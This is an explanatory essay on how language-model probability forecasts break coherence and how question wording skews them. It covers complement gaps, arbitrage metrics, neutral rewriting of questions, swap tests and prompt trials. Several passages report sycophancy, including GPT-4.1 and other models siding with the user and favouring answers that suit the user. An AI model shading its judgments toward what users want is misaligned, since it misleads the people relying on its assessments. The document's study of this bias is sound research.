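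The averaging identity implies that an equal-weight average beats the direct forecasts only if the implied forecasts' Brier score is worse by less than half the mean squared gap between the two. That limit is 0.005 for gaps of 10 percentage points and 0.02 for gaps of 20. A fair test should also compare this average with the average of two runs of the original question, since adding a second run can itself reduce random variation.

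### Complementary judgments in people

People usually give coherent answers about two complementary events. Tversky and Koehler explain this in *Support Theory* (1994), which proposes that people judge how much support the evidence gives each hypothesis and then compare the two:

P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

The probabilities of A and B add up to 1 by construction. Dividing each of the model's two answers by their sum uses the same formula, with the answers in place of the support. With three or more possible outcomes, people's separate estimates typically add up to more than 1.

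In *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, Windschitl (2000) tested whether people's feelings of certainty are as coherent as the numerical probabilities they give. In the study, 440 students read short stories with two, three or four possible outcomes. Each story had one version with strong evidence for every outcome and another with weak evidence. Some students answered in percentages, and others chose phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain".

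In a story about two candidates for a political award, students' percentages added up to 99% on average when the evidence was weak and 105% when it was strong. For a Senate race with three outcomes, the totals were 115% and 126%. The verbal answers were less balanced even with two outcomes. When scored from 0 to 10 for each candidate, they totaled 10.3 with weak evidence and 12.4 with strong evidence, because students felt that both candidates were likely to win when both looked good.

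Windschitl's explanation is that a percentage scale reminds people that two answers should add up to 100%. The students also answered the questions about each story together, so they could adjust one number to fit the other. A model that gets the questions in separate sessions can't do this. Part of the difference between people and language models may therefore come from how researchers ask the questions.

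People can give incoherent probabilities too. In experiments by McKenzie (1998), as described by Windschitl, some participants learned the symptoms of two fictitious diseases separately, then estimated the chance that a patient had one disease and later the chance of the other. The two estimates tended to add up to more than 100% when the symptoms fitted both diseases, and to less than 100% when they fitted neither. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz also found conditions under which people's totals fall below 100%. PaLM 2's estimates also added up to less than 100%.

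If language models also focus on the evidence for whichever event the question states, the complement gap will vary with that evidence. Two strong candidates might get 80% and 60%, and two weak ones 40% and 20%. Averaging gives the first candidate 60% in both cases. The second question would then add evidence the model neglected in its first answer, as well as cancel any fixed bias. This could improve discrimination, which subtracting the same number of points from every forecast cannot do.

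### The gap as a guaranteed profit

A 10-point gap is a more serious error when one of the probabilities is close to 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues account for this with an arbitrage metric. They treat forecasts as prices in a market where a trader who moves the price of an event from *p*₀ to *p* earns log *p* − log *p*₀ if the event happens and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *p*₀) if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

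For a negation pair, the trader moves the two prices to *p* and 1 − *p*. The guaranteed profit is largest when the trader earns the same amount whether or not the event happens. Solving for *p* gives the log-odds average from above. With *F*(*P*) for the forecast of the event and *F*(¬*P*) for the forecast of its complement, the profit is:

*V* = −2 log[√(*F*(*P*)(1 − *F*(¬*P*))) + √((1 − *F*(*P*))*F*(¬*P*))]

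Answers of 70% and 40% give a profit of 0.011. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what 50% and 60% give. The sum of 89% and 1% is also 10 points away from 100%, but those answers give a profit of 0.057.

The profit is also the amount by which the log-odds average improves the pair's total log score, another strictly proper score. But the log-odds average can make the Brier score worse. Suppose the direct and implied forecasts are 99% and 50%, and the event doesn't happen. Their mean squared error is 0.615. The log-odds average is 90.9% and has a squared error of 0.826, while the simple average is 74.5% and has a squared error of 0.555.

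Paleka and colleagues applied the metric to 200 negation pairs from forecasting platforms and 300 generated from news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the threshold on 58% of the platform pairs and 52% of the news pairs. Its average violation was 0.07 on the platform pairs and 0.08 on the news pairs. Answering 50% to a question and 75% to its negation would produce a violation of about 0.07.

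Instability under any change of wording, rather than negation, could explain most of o1-mini's failures. When the second question only paraphrased the first, the model exceeded the threshold almost as often as it did for negations, on 56% of platform pairs and 53% of news pairs. On news questions, the older gpt-4o-mini failed 43% of negation pairs but only 27% of paraphrase pairs, so negation itself seems to have caused some of its failures.

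Negation violations are also a poor way to choose between forecasters, because they correlated negatively with Brier scores on news questions. With only about a dozen forecasters, that correlation could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect a positive one. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tracked Brier scores more consistently, with correlations of 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions.

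A check on conditional probabilities did much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation check but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The conditional check is therefore harder to pass without knowing something about the events.

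### Enforcing coherence with ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether correcting the violations improves accuracy. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model about an event and its negation and returns the log-odds average. Recursion depth 0 is the uncorrected model, depth 1 applies this procedure once, and each further depth applies it to the forecasts from the depth before. The results below are for gpt-4o-mini on news questions.

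| Recursion depth | Average negation violation | Pairs over the threshold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 43% | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 33% | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 22% | 0.202 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 11% | 0.201 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 9% | 0.201 |

The forecasts became much more coherent but less accurate. Almost all the loss in accuracy came at depth 1, where the Brier score worsened by 0.019. Further recursion improved coherence but did not recover the lost accuracy.

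A third of the pairs still failed after the first correction because the system corrects the event's forecast using the negation, but corrects the negation's forecast using a newly written negation of the negation. This double negative may differ from the original question and get a different answer. Someone who needs only one pair can avoid the problem by using the same two answers to correct both forecasts. Answers of 70% and 40% then become 65.2% and 34.8%, which are coherent without any recursion.

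Greater depth also gives less weight to the original question. Paleka and colleagues show that for paraphrases the result is a weighted average in log-odds. The same calculation applies to negations once each answer about the complement is converted to a probability for the original event. At depth 4, the original question has a weight of 1/16, its negation 4/16, the double negative 6/16, and the triple and quadruple negatives 5/16 together. If the rewriting changes the question's meaning, it can therefore have a large effect on the final forecast.

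Enforcing one rule of probability also made the forecasts break others more often. From depth 0 to depth 4, the violation rate on questions about two events both happening rose from 20% to 65%. The average violation across the paper's ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046.

A parallel experiment with paraphrases helps explain the loss of accuracy. It used the same model and combined forecasts in the same way, but the second question was a paraphrase instead of a negation. At depth 1 the Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.176, so neither asking two questions nor averaging the log-odds can explain the loss by itself. More likely, gpt-4o-mini forecast less accurately when the question was negated, as PaLM 2 did. Current models may handle negation better, which could be tested by scoring the implied forecasts separately on resolved questions before averaging them with the direct ones.

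Making forecasts more accurate may improve their coherence more reliably than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), by Isaiah Andrews, cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. This training also reduced the model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' coherence checks.

### Coherence in stock-return forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested a larger set of related events, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date from August to December 2025. For each combination, they gave the model the stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The model forecast the next day's return, which could fall into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events, which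 form seven complementary pairs. In the main test, the model answered each question in a separate session.

The study measured incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked against the model's 14 probabilities. For a single complementary pair, this profit is half the difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 1. If the model gives an event 70% and its complement 40%, a bettor who sells half a unit of each collects 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whichever one occurs, for a profit of 0.05.

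The profits varied widely across 15 models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average, about 0.002, equivalent to a complement gap of only 0.4 points. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199, equivalent to a gap of about 40 points. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but they ranked the models in a very similar order to the profits, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

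This close relationship may not extend to questions about politics or business. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, so the models had little chance to show knowledge beyond the usual frequencies. If scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, someone who knew only that distribution would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, which is in the middle of the models' range. A model can do well on this test by stating sensible frequencies, and a consistent set of frequencies is also coherent. Forecasting an election also requires knowledge of the particular case.

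Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study how the prompt affects coherence. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent. Telling the model to count these frequencies itself and start from them made the forecasts less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company. The effect of adding news matters for other kinds of forecasting, where prompts often include it. The forecasts were also less coherent when the set included joint events, such as two stocks both rising on the same day.

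### Asking about both events in one prompt

Putting related questions in the same prompt had a larger effect. Incoherence fell when Andrews and Sarkar asked about an event and its complement together, and almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events at once. The remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding would produce. But pairing less closely related events raised incoherence.

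In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar pattern with ForecastBench questions about future events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 groups of related questions covering three rules of probability. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, their answers broke the rule in more than half of the groups for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered a group's questions in one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group out of 30 for Gemma.

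Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a set of beliefs that persists across conversations. Their results don't show whether seeing the questions together improves forecasts, because none of these joint-question experiments measured accuracy. Two quite different processes could also produce the same coherent answers.

In the exam example, a model might consider the reasons for passing and failing before giving either number. If this removed its acquiescence, it would answer 66% and 34%. Alternatively, it might answer the first question as if it had appeared alone, with 70%, and subtract to get 30% for the second. Both pairs add up to 100%, but in the second pair the forecast for passing still contains all 4 points of acquiescence, which can no longer be detected from the sum. If the questions were asked separately, the model would answer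 70% for passing and 38% for failing. The second answer implies a 62% chance of passing, and averaging that with 70% gives 66%.

Changing the order of the questions would help tell these processes apart. If the model answers the first question and subtracts, asking about failure first would give 38% for failing and 62% for passing. If it considers both sides before answering, it would still give 66% for passing. Averaging the two orders would give 66% in either case. Andrews and Sarkar randomized the order of the questions within each prompt, but they used the answers to measure coherence, not to look for this difference.

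Simple arithmetic could explain the existing evidence quite well. For the 14 stock events, a model can choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them to get the rest. Seeing the other answers also seems to matter more than knowing that the events are related. In one of Kotawala's examples, four models were each shown only one of four sectors and estimated the chance that the largest US AI startup to go public in 2026 would come from it. Their answers added up to 250%. Prompts that told models about such divisions did not solve the problem.

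Even so, arithmetic may sometimes change a judgment. In Windschitl's second experiment, some participants gave numerical probabilities before making a choice. Doing so made their choices more consistent with treating the two outcomes as complementary. One could run a similar test on a language model by asking it for probabilities and then for a decision that depends on them.

For now, separate questions are better for finding and removing acquiescence. A joint prompt is useful when someone needs a full set of probabilities that sum to 1, but neither approach reduces desirability bias.

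## Rewriting the question in neutral terms

Asking about the complement removes acquiescence, but it leaves desirability bias and part of the effect of tone. Neutral re-description targets these two errors by removing emotive words, stakes and hopes from the question while keeping the event and resolution rules the same. In the additive model, a perfect rewrite sets the tone term to zero. It reduces desirability bias only if it hides which outcome is good, and it doesn't affect acquiescence, because the new question still states an event.

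### Separate calls for rewriting and forecasting

1. The first call reads the original question and copies out the event, the deadline and the resolution rules. It keeps the background facts and drops emotive words, stakes and the asker's hopes. It replaces a name with a neutral label if the name reveals which outcome most people would want.
2. The second call receives only the rewritten text and returns a probability.

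Suppose a resident sends this question in January 2027:

> For eight years our town has fought to save the maternity ward where my daughter was born. Will the hospital board finally see sense and throw out this heartless closure plan? Two of the nine members have said they'll vote against it, though consultants claim that closing the ward would save £4 million a year. The question resolves Yes if the minutes record a vote to reject the plan by March 31, 2027.

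The first call might turn it into this:

> A nine-member hospital board is considering a plan to close a maternity ward. Local residents have opposed closure for eight years. Two members have said they will vote against the plan. Consultants estimate that closing the ward would save £4 million a year. Will the board vote to reject the plan? The question resolves Yes if the minutes record a vote to reject the plan by March 31, 2027.

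The neutral version leaves out the daughter and the words "heartless" and "finally see sense". It keeps the eight years of opposition because a long campaign may affect the vote. It replaces "claim" with "estimate" because "claim" hints that the consultants are wrong. The wording of the resolution rule is unchanged.

Most people would want a maternity ward to stay open, so a stricter rewrite could call it "a hospital department". That would hide more of the desirability, but it would lose information if boards treat maternity wards differently from other departments. Hiding names also prevents the second call from searching for news about the case, so the search has to come first, and the first call then has to summarize the results in neutral words.

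Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested an early version of this pipeline on 200 trivia prompts in which the asker also suggested an answer or rejected the correct one. Llama-2-70B-chat first extracted the question and any unbiased context, then answered from the extract. The askers' opinions lowered accuracy, and the last column below shows how much of that loss each method recovered.

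| Text the model answered from | Correct answers | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original with the opinion | 62.8% | 0% |
| Original plus an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% | 46% |
| Original and extract together | 74.5% | 61% |
| Extract only | 80.3% | 91% |
| Question without any opinion | 82.0% | 100% |

Keeping the original text alongside the extract reduced the benefit by about a third. When the asker suggested the correct answer, the model did better with that opinion than without it, and extraction removed this advantage. The model is old and the questions had known answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to forecasting.

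### Withholding a cue and ignoring it

Telling the model to ignore the asker's hopes adds one sentence to the prompt and needs no extra call. But those hopes are still in the model's context, and it has to estimate what it would have answered without them. If a first call removes them from the question and a second call forecasts from only the rewritten version, the model doesn't have to make this estimate.

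Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also asked a blinded version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between each answer and the answer to the blinded version. A distance of 3.85 is enough to move a 50% chance of answering "yes" to 98%.

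| Text the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Full text and a redacted copy, with an instruction to use only the copy | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, even though the average differences between racial and gender groups mostly shrank. Someone who looked only at those averages would have thought the instructions helped. If forecasts behave the same way, an instruction to ignore the asker's hopes could reduce the average bias while making individual forecasts worse.

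A fresh call that receives only the redacted text can't respond to race or gender. Christian and Mazor also showed the models this blinded answer and let them make the final decision. The models usually followed it, but in a second experiment, about disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 followed it more often when it favored the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). A forecasting pipeline should therefore report the fresh call's probability without passing it back to a model that has read the original question.

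The rewrite should also be a fixed step rather than one the model can choose to skip. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender and let it decide whether to consult a blinded copy of itself, it did so in only 24% of cases.

Instructions against sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, also had unpredictable effects. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic turned its bias toward the user into a bias against the user. *SWAY* (2026) reports the same kind of overcorrection in Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, while a similar instruction made a Llama model agree with the user more. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites earlier work in which sycophancy increased as users went from asking a question to stating a view to expressing conviction. A rewriter should therefore delete "I'm sure the board will reject it", even if the rest of the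 question is neutral.

Christian and Mazor used decisions and disputes that had no correct answers, so their results show how to make a model disregard a cue but not whether doing so improves accuracy.

### The swap test for desirability

The swap test measures how much a forecast depends on who benefits by exchanging the beneficiaries and keeping all the evidence the same. It can follow the design that Christian and Mazor used for disputes. They wrote two accounts of each of 60 disputes and showed the model both accounts in full in every prompt. They swapped the labels "my side" and "their side" between the accounts and also reversed the order of the accounts, which made 240 prompts. On average, GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 higher in log-odds when the position was the user's.

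A forecasting version could involve two firms, A and B, bidding for a contract. The background describes both bids, and the question is whether A will win. The asker works for A in one version and for B in the other. With an unbiased forecast of 60%, 4 points of acquiescence and 6 points of desirability, the model would answer:

- 60 + 4 + 6 = 70% if the asker works for A
- 60 + 4 − 6 = 58% if the asker works for B

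The desirability bias is half the difference between the two answers, or 6 points. Acquiescence cancels in the difference because both versions ask about the same event. The average of the two answers is 64%, which still includes acquiescence but not desirability. Also asking in each version for the probability that A does not win would give 38% and 50%, which imply 62% and 50% for A winning. The average of all four forecasts is the unbiased 60%. This assumes that the desirability bias is equally large in both directions.

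A test that swaps details in a question must not change the evidence. For example, exchanging "Republican" and "Democrat" in a question about a US Senate race in a conservative state changes the candidates' chances. Saying that the asker works for firm A can also add evidence, since an employee might know something about the firm's bid. The experimenter should therefore assign the asker's employer at random and say so in the prompt.

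For events that are good or bad for nearly everyone, the experimenter can swap a good consequence for a bad one, or the reverse, and keep the evidence the same. For example, the question could be whether a river will rise above 3 meters, given the same gauge readings and rainfall forecast in both versions. In one version this level floods homes, and in the other it refills a town's reservoir.

Biases on individual questions can cancel out in the average difference. GPT-4.1 favored the user on average, but it favored the other person in a minority of the disputes. The average absolute difference is therefore worth reporting and comparing with the difference between repeated runs of the same version.

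In a similar experiment, *OptimismBench* changed the subject of the scenarios from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend", and the results for two models changed by less than 2 points. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that sycophancy doesn't explain the models' bias. But the experiment didn't reverse which outcome was desirable, because passing the exam is good for the student in all three versions. The result suggests only that a rewriter doesn't need to change the grammatical person.

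### Which sentences are evidence

A rewriter can decide which sentences to keep by asking whether each one would be more likely to appear if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. A sentence with a ratio of 1 should not change the forecast.

Andrews and Sarkar tested sentences with ratios close to 1 in their study of stock-return forecasts. They gave GPT-OSS-120B the usual past returns, followed by one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast. In these notes, the requester:

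- had drunk coffee that morning
- had a phone battery at 70%
- had invested about 10% of their savings in the company
- was scared about what the stock might do
- loved gambling
- felt optimistic
- knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%

Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The notes about a gut feeling and optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed betting profit about tenfold from its baseline of 0.002. Andrews and Sarkar list significant increases for every note except the one about a love of gambling.

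A stray 70% in a note can make forecasts incoherent because the same note accompanies every question. If the model would give 50% to both an event and its complement, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 70%, both become 52% and they sum to 104%. General optimism may have a similar effect if the model applies it to whichever event the question states.

Measuring incoherence also does not detect a note that raises one forecast and lowers its complement by the same amount, as desirability does. Andrews and Sarkar don't report Brier scores for the notes, so it is unclear whether the forecasts became less accurate. Naming the company also raised incoherence, but a company's name can be real evidence, so a rewriter that deleted everything that raised incoherence would remove useful information.

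In another experiment, Cho and Koshiyama added one favorable or unfavorable sentence to each scenario. Favorable sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavorable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The total difference between favorable and unfavorable versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama call this "narrative susceptibility" and describe it as a framing effect.

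However, many of these sentences contain evidence that a forecaster would be wrong to ignore. One is that the student has already answered several practice questions correctly. For a startup, the favorable sentence is that it has kept several customers through multiple contract cycles, and the unfavorable one is that its expenses are growing almost as fast as its revenue.

The size of the shift is also plausible. Moving from 50% to 64% requires a likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.36, or about 1.8. That ratio would be correct if students who go on to pass were 1.8 times as likely to have answered the practice questions correctly as students who go on to fail. Nobody can check this for invented students, so the experiment can't show whether the forecasts moved by the right amount.

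| Sentence | Bearing on the event | What the rewriter should do |
|---|---|---|
| The student got several practice questions right | Direct evidence | Keep it |
| The requester's phone battery is at 70% | None | Delete it |
| A small shareholder feels optimistic about the stock | Very little | Delete it |
| A member of the hospital board expects the plan to fail | Possibly a lot | Keep the forecast and the person's role, in neutral words |

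Deleting all opinions would treat the opinions in the last two rows alike, even though the board member probably knows more about the event than the shareholder does.

### Framing in factual answers, advice and fairness tests

Several other studies measure how wording affects models on tasks other than forecasting. In *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), nine open models classified legal, financial and medical cases, for example by deciding which area of law a person's problem belonged to. With a neutral multiple-choice question, they were right 55% to 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 90% when the question favored the correct option. When it favored a wrong option, accuracy was 48% to 62%, and seven of the nine models did worse than with the neutral question. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording would help, so the neutral question is safer.

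Kim and colleagues also point out that a yes-or-no question can't be neutral in this sense, because it has to name one of the options. The same is true of a binary forecasting question, so rewriting it doesn't remove acquiescence. If an event has several possible outcomes, the rewriter can list them all and ask for the probability of each.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured whether models' advice changed with the wording, but did not score whether the advice was correct. Each of their 240 scenarios described a consequential choice, such as whether to have a medical treatment, and worded the same probability of success in different ways. One version might mention an 80% chance of success and another a 20% chance of not succeeding. Across seven models, the recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. Nearly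 all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no".

They then tested two remedies on 32 scenarios with three models. Stating both probabilities, 80% for success and 20% for no success, reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% disagreement between repeated runs of one version. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and look past the wording reduced the rate only to 22.8%. As in Christian and Mazor's experiments, changing the text worked better than asking the model to compensate for it. When the background includes a base rate, a rewriter can state both sides of it, for example that regulators approved 80% of similar drugs and rejected 20%.

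Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested a method that keeps the question's original wording. In four calls, the model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. They tested the method on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, using benchmarks of social stereotypes, harmful replies and discrimination in yes-or-no decisions.

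On the stereotype benchmark, DeFrame reduced the bias score by 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92%. The bias score includes accuracy, but the test used only questions with too little information to answer, so the correct choice was always "Unknown". A model that chose "Unknown" every time would score zero on both measures. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would preserve a forecaster's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

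The opposite framing also contributed less than the other steps in some tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about disability, revising the answer without any rewriting lowered the bias score from 7.0 to 1.5. Adding the guideline lowered it to 0.5, and adding the opposite framing to 0.2. Lim and colleagues didn't test a version that withheld the original question.

### Errors in the rewrite

A rewrite that changes the resolution rules can add more error than the wording it was supposed to correct. In the hospital question, a rewriter might ask whether the plan will "fail to win approval by March 31" instead of whether the board will reject it, so a postponed vote would also count as Yes. If there is a 30% chance of rejection and a 20% chance of postponement, the correct forecast is 30% for the original question and 50% for the new one. Using 50% for the original adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected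 Brier score, sixteen times as much as a 5-point bias from tone. The safest approach is to copy the rules with ordinary software and let the model rewrite only the title and background. A separate model call can then check that the new title still matches the rules.

The rewriter can also delete too much. Weston and Sukhbaatar found that weaker models sometimes cut off long passages when copying them, and some left out the question unless the prompt emphasized it. Christian and Mazor saw models send their blinded copies a description of the case without the question, as if the copies could read the earlier conversation.

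Hiding a name can keep the model from using anything it knows about a person or company. The forecast may then move toward the base rate for similar cases, which reduces discrimination even if calibration stays good. In a backtest, part of the apparent loss in discrimination may occur because the model is less able to use leaked information about the outcome.

Some cues remain after the rewrite. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender, its messages to the blinded copy never stated either explicitly, but 33% still contained gendered pronouns. The figure was 78% for Qwen2.5-7B. In a forecasting question with the party name removed, a slogan or a candidate's best-known policy could still reveal the party.

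A rewriter may also add tone, especially if it treats pleasant wording as neutral. Lim and colleagues found that models showed more bias under negative wording on the stereotype benchmark, but gave more harmful replies under positive wording on another benchmark. Swapping grim words for cheerful ones could therefore replace one bias with another, so the rewrite of a question about deaths should use the word "deaths".

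A forecaster can check for leftover tone by writing a hopeful and a fearful version of the same question and rewriting both in neutral terms. If the forecasts from the two rewrites differ by more than repeated forecasts from one rewrite vary among themselves, some of the original tone has survived or the rewriter has changed the content. Averaging forecasts over several rewrites can reduce the effect of these errors, except those that all the rewrites share.

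This check measures consistency. To test accuracy, researchers could take neutrally worded questions from a forecasting benchmark, add hopeful or fearful language at random, and collect forecasts for four versions before the events resolve: the original, the loaded version, the loaded version with an instruction to ignore its tone, and the rewrite. Forecasts for the original would show how much accuracy the rewrite could recover, as the trivia questions without opinions did for Weston and Sukhbaatar. If the original forecasts are right on average and near 50%, detecting the gain from removing a 10-point shift would take about 784 independent questions.

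The rewriter should also be run on the original neutral questions. These have little tone to remove, so any loss of accuracy would come mainly from the rewriter's mistakes. The closest existing result on real forecasts is the gain Paleka and colleagues got from averaging in the forecast for a paraphrased question, but their paraphrases weren't meant to be more neutral, and the averaging may explain the gain.

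## Consider-the-opposite prompts and written warnings

Consider-the-opposite prompts and written warnings add instructions to a question without changing its original wording. A consider-the-opposite prompt tells the model to list reasons its first answer could be wrong before it gives a number. A written warning names a bias, such as optimism or overconfidence, and tells the model to avoid it.

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested similar instructions on people. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People tend to rate the study that supports their view as the better one, and then become more convinced of that view. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible did little to change this, but asking them whether they would have rated a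 study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias. The instruction to be objective probably did little because people who already think they are being fair don't know what to do differently.

The participants had both studies in front of them, but a forecasting model often has to generate the counter-arguments itself, so the result also depends on the information available to it.

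### Which errors counter-arguments can remove

In the exam example, the model gives the student a 70% chance of passing when the unbiased chance is 60%. The extra 10 points might come from the model focusing on the student's good attendance and neglecting the unfamiliar topics. Listing reasons for failure could lead it to consider those topics. This would reduce both acquiescence and desirability effects, because both favor passing here.

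A consider-the-opposite prompt doesn't specify how far the model should move its forecast. Counter-arguments lower high forecasts and raise low ones, so the prompt should generally pull forecasts toward 50%. This helps an overconfident model but harms an underconfident one. Suppose a model lowers a group of forecasts from 80% to 70%. If 70% of the events happen, the expected Brier score improves by 0.01. If 90% happen, it gets worse by 0.03.

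Language models can be underconfident. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a forecasting system on GPT-4 and found that events it rated close to 0% happened less often than it forecast, and events it rated close to 100% happened more often. They suspect that safety training made the model hedge.

Asking for reasons on both sides avoids inherently pushing the model away from its first answer, but it can create a false balance. A list with three reasons for and three against looks like an even chance, even if one reason is decisive. Halawi and colleagues therefore told the model to weigh the reasons by importance before making an initial forecast, then check for over- or underconfidence, consider base rates and revise the forecast if necessary.

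### The 38-prompt trial

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all now several generations old. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the training data of all four models ended, and the models received no news articles. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed an instruction.

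A statistical model estimated how much each prompt changed the Brier score relative to the control, allowing for differences between questions and between language models. The table shows the ten prompts that asked for opposing arguments, alternative answers or a review of the first answer. The last column shows the forecasts' average distance from 50%, which was 13.4 points for the control.

| Prompt | Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% |
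|---|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | List reasons why the outcome is likely or unlikely | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | Imagine that the event has happened a year from now and explain why, then imagine that it hasn't | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Scenario analysis | Imagine scenarios in which the event does or doesn't occur | −0.007 | 14.7 |
| Metacognition | Reflect on the prediction and on anything overlooked | −0.005 | 14.9 |
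| Counterfactual reasoning | Consider how things would differ if a past outcome had been different | −0.004 | 16.2 |
| Self-critique | Explain the reasoning, look for errors and correct them | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Simulated debate | Write a three-turn debate, then analyze it | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Simulated dialogue | Write a discussion between Alex, who believes yes, and Morgan, who argues for no | +0.009 | 13.9 |
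| Self-consistency | Reason in three different ways and find the most consistent answer | +0.009 | 16.3 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five candidate answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Some of these instructions fit forecasting better than others. The premortem is set a year ahead, but the questions resolved within weeks. Counterfactual reasoning involves imagining a different past, so it may produce no arguments about the event being forecast.

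All ten prompts moved the forecasts further from 50% on average, although they were expected to pull them closer. This is probably because the control led to quick, cautious answers and any reasoning made the answers more decisive.

This also makes the small gains hard to attribute to opposing arguments. Asking the models to reason step by step, without mentioning opposing arguments, improved the score by 0.011. Telling them to take a deep breath improved it by 0.005, slightly more than self-critique did. The next table gives the results for 18 prompts that have little to do with opposing arguments, warnings or base rates.

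| Type of instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Step by step −0.011; state a general principle first −0.011 |
| Reading the question | Paraphrase it −0.008; repeat it −0.006; read it twice −0.005 |
| Breaking the problem down | By time period −0.008; by key event +0.007; into components to estimate +0.008 |
| Describing uncertainty | Give a prediction interval −0.006; list sources of uncertainty −0.005 |
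| Stakes and scoring | Appeal to the user's career +0.004; high personal stakes +0.004; offer a tip +0.006; explain the Brier score +0.006 |
| Role, mood and format | Deep breath −0.005; superforecaster role −0.001; structured layout 0.000; permission to abstain 0.000 |

The tip promised $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and nothing for 50%, so it rewarded extreme forecasts instead of accurate ones.

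### What the trial could detect

Only two of the 37 changes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and both were for the worse: propose-evaluate-select (+0.033) and a prompt for Bayesian reasoning (+0.030). The largest improvement was −0.014, for a prompt about the frequency of similar cases. This estimate is 2.56 standard errors from zero, which would give a p-value of about 0.010 if it were the only test.

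Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It starts by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and dividing by that p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. The frequency prompt had the third-smallest p-value, so the corrected value is 0.0104 × 37 / 3 = 0.128. They list 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one, so they seem to have applied the correction twice. The frequency prompt isn't significant with either value.

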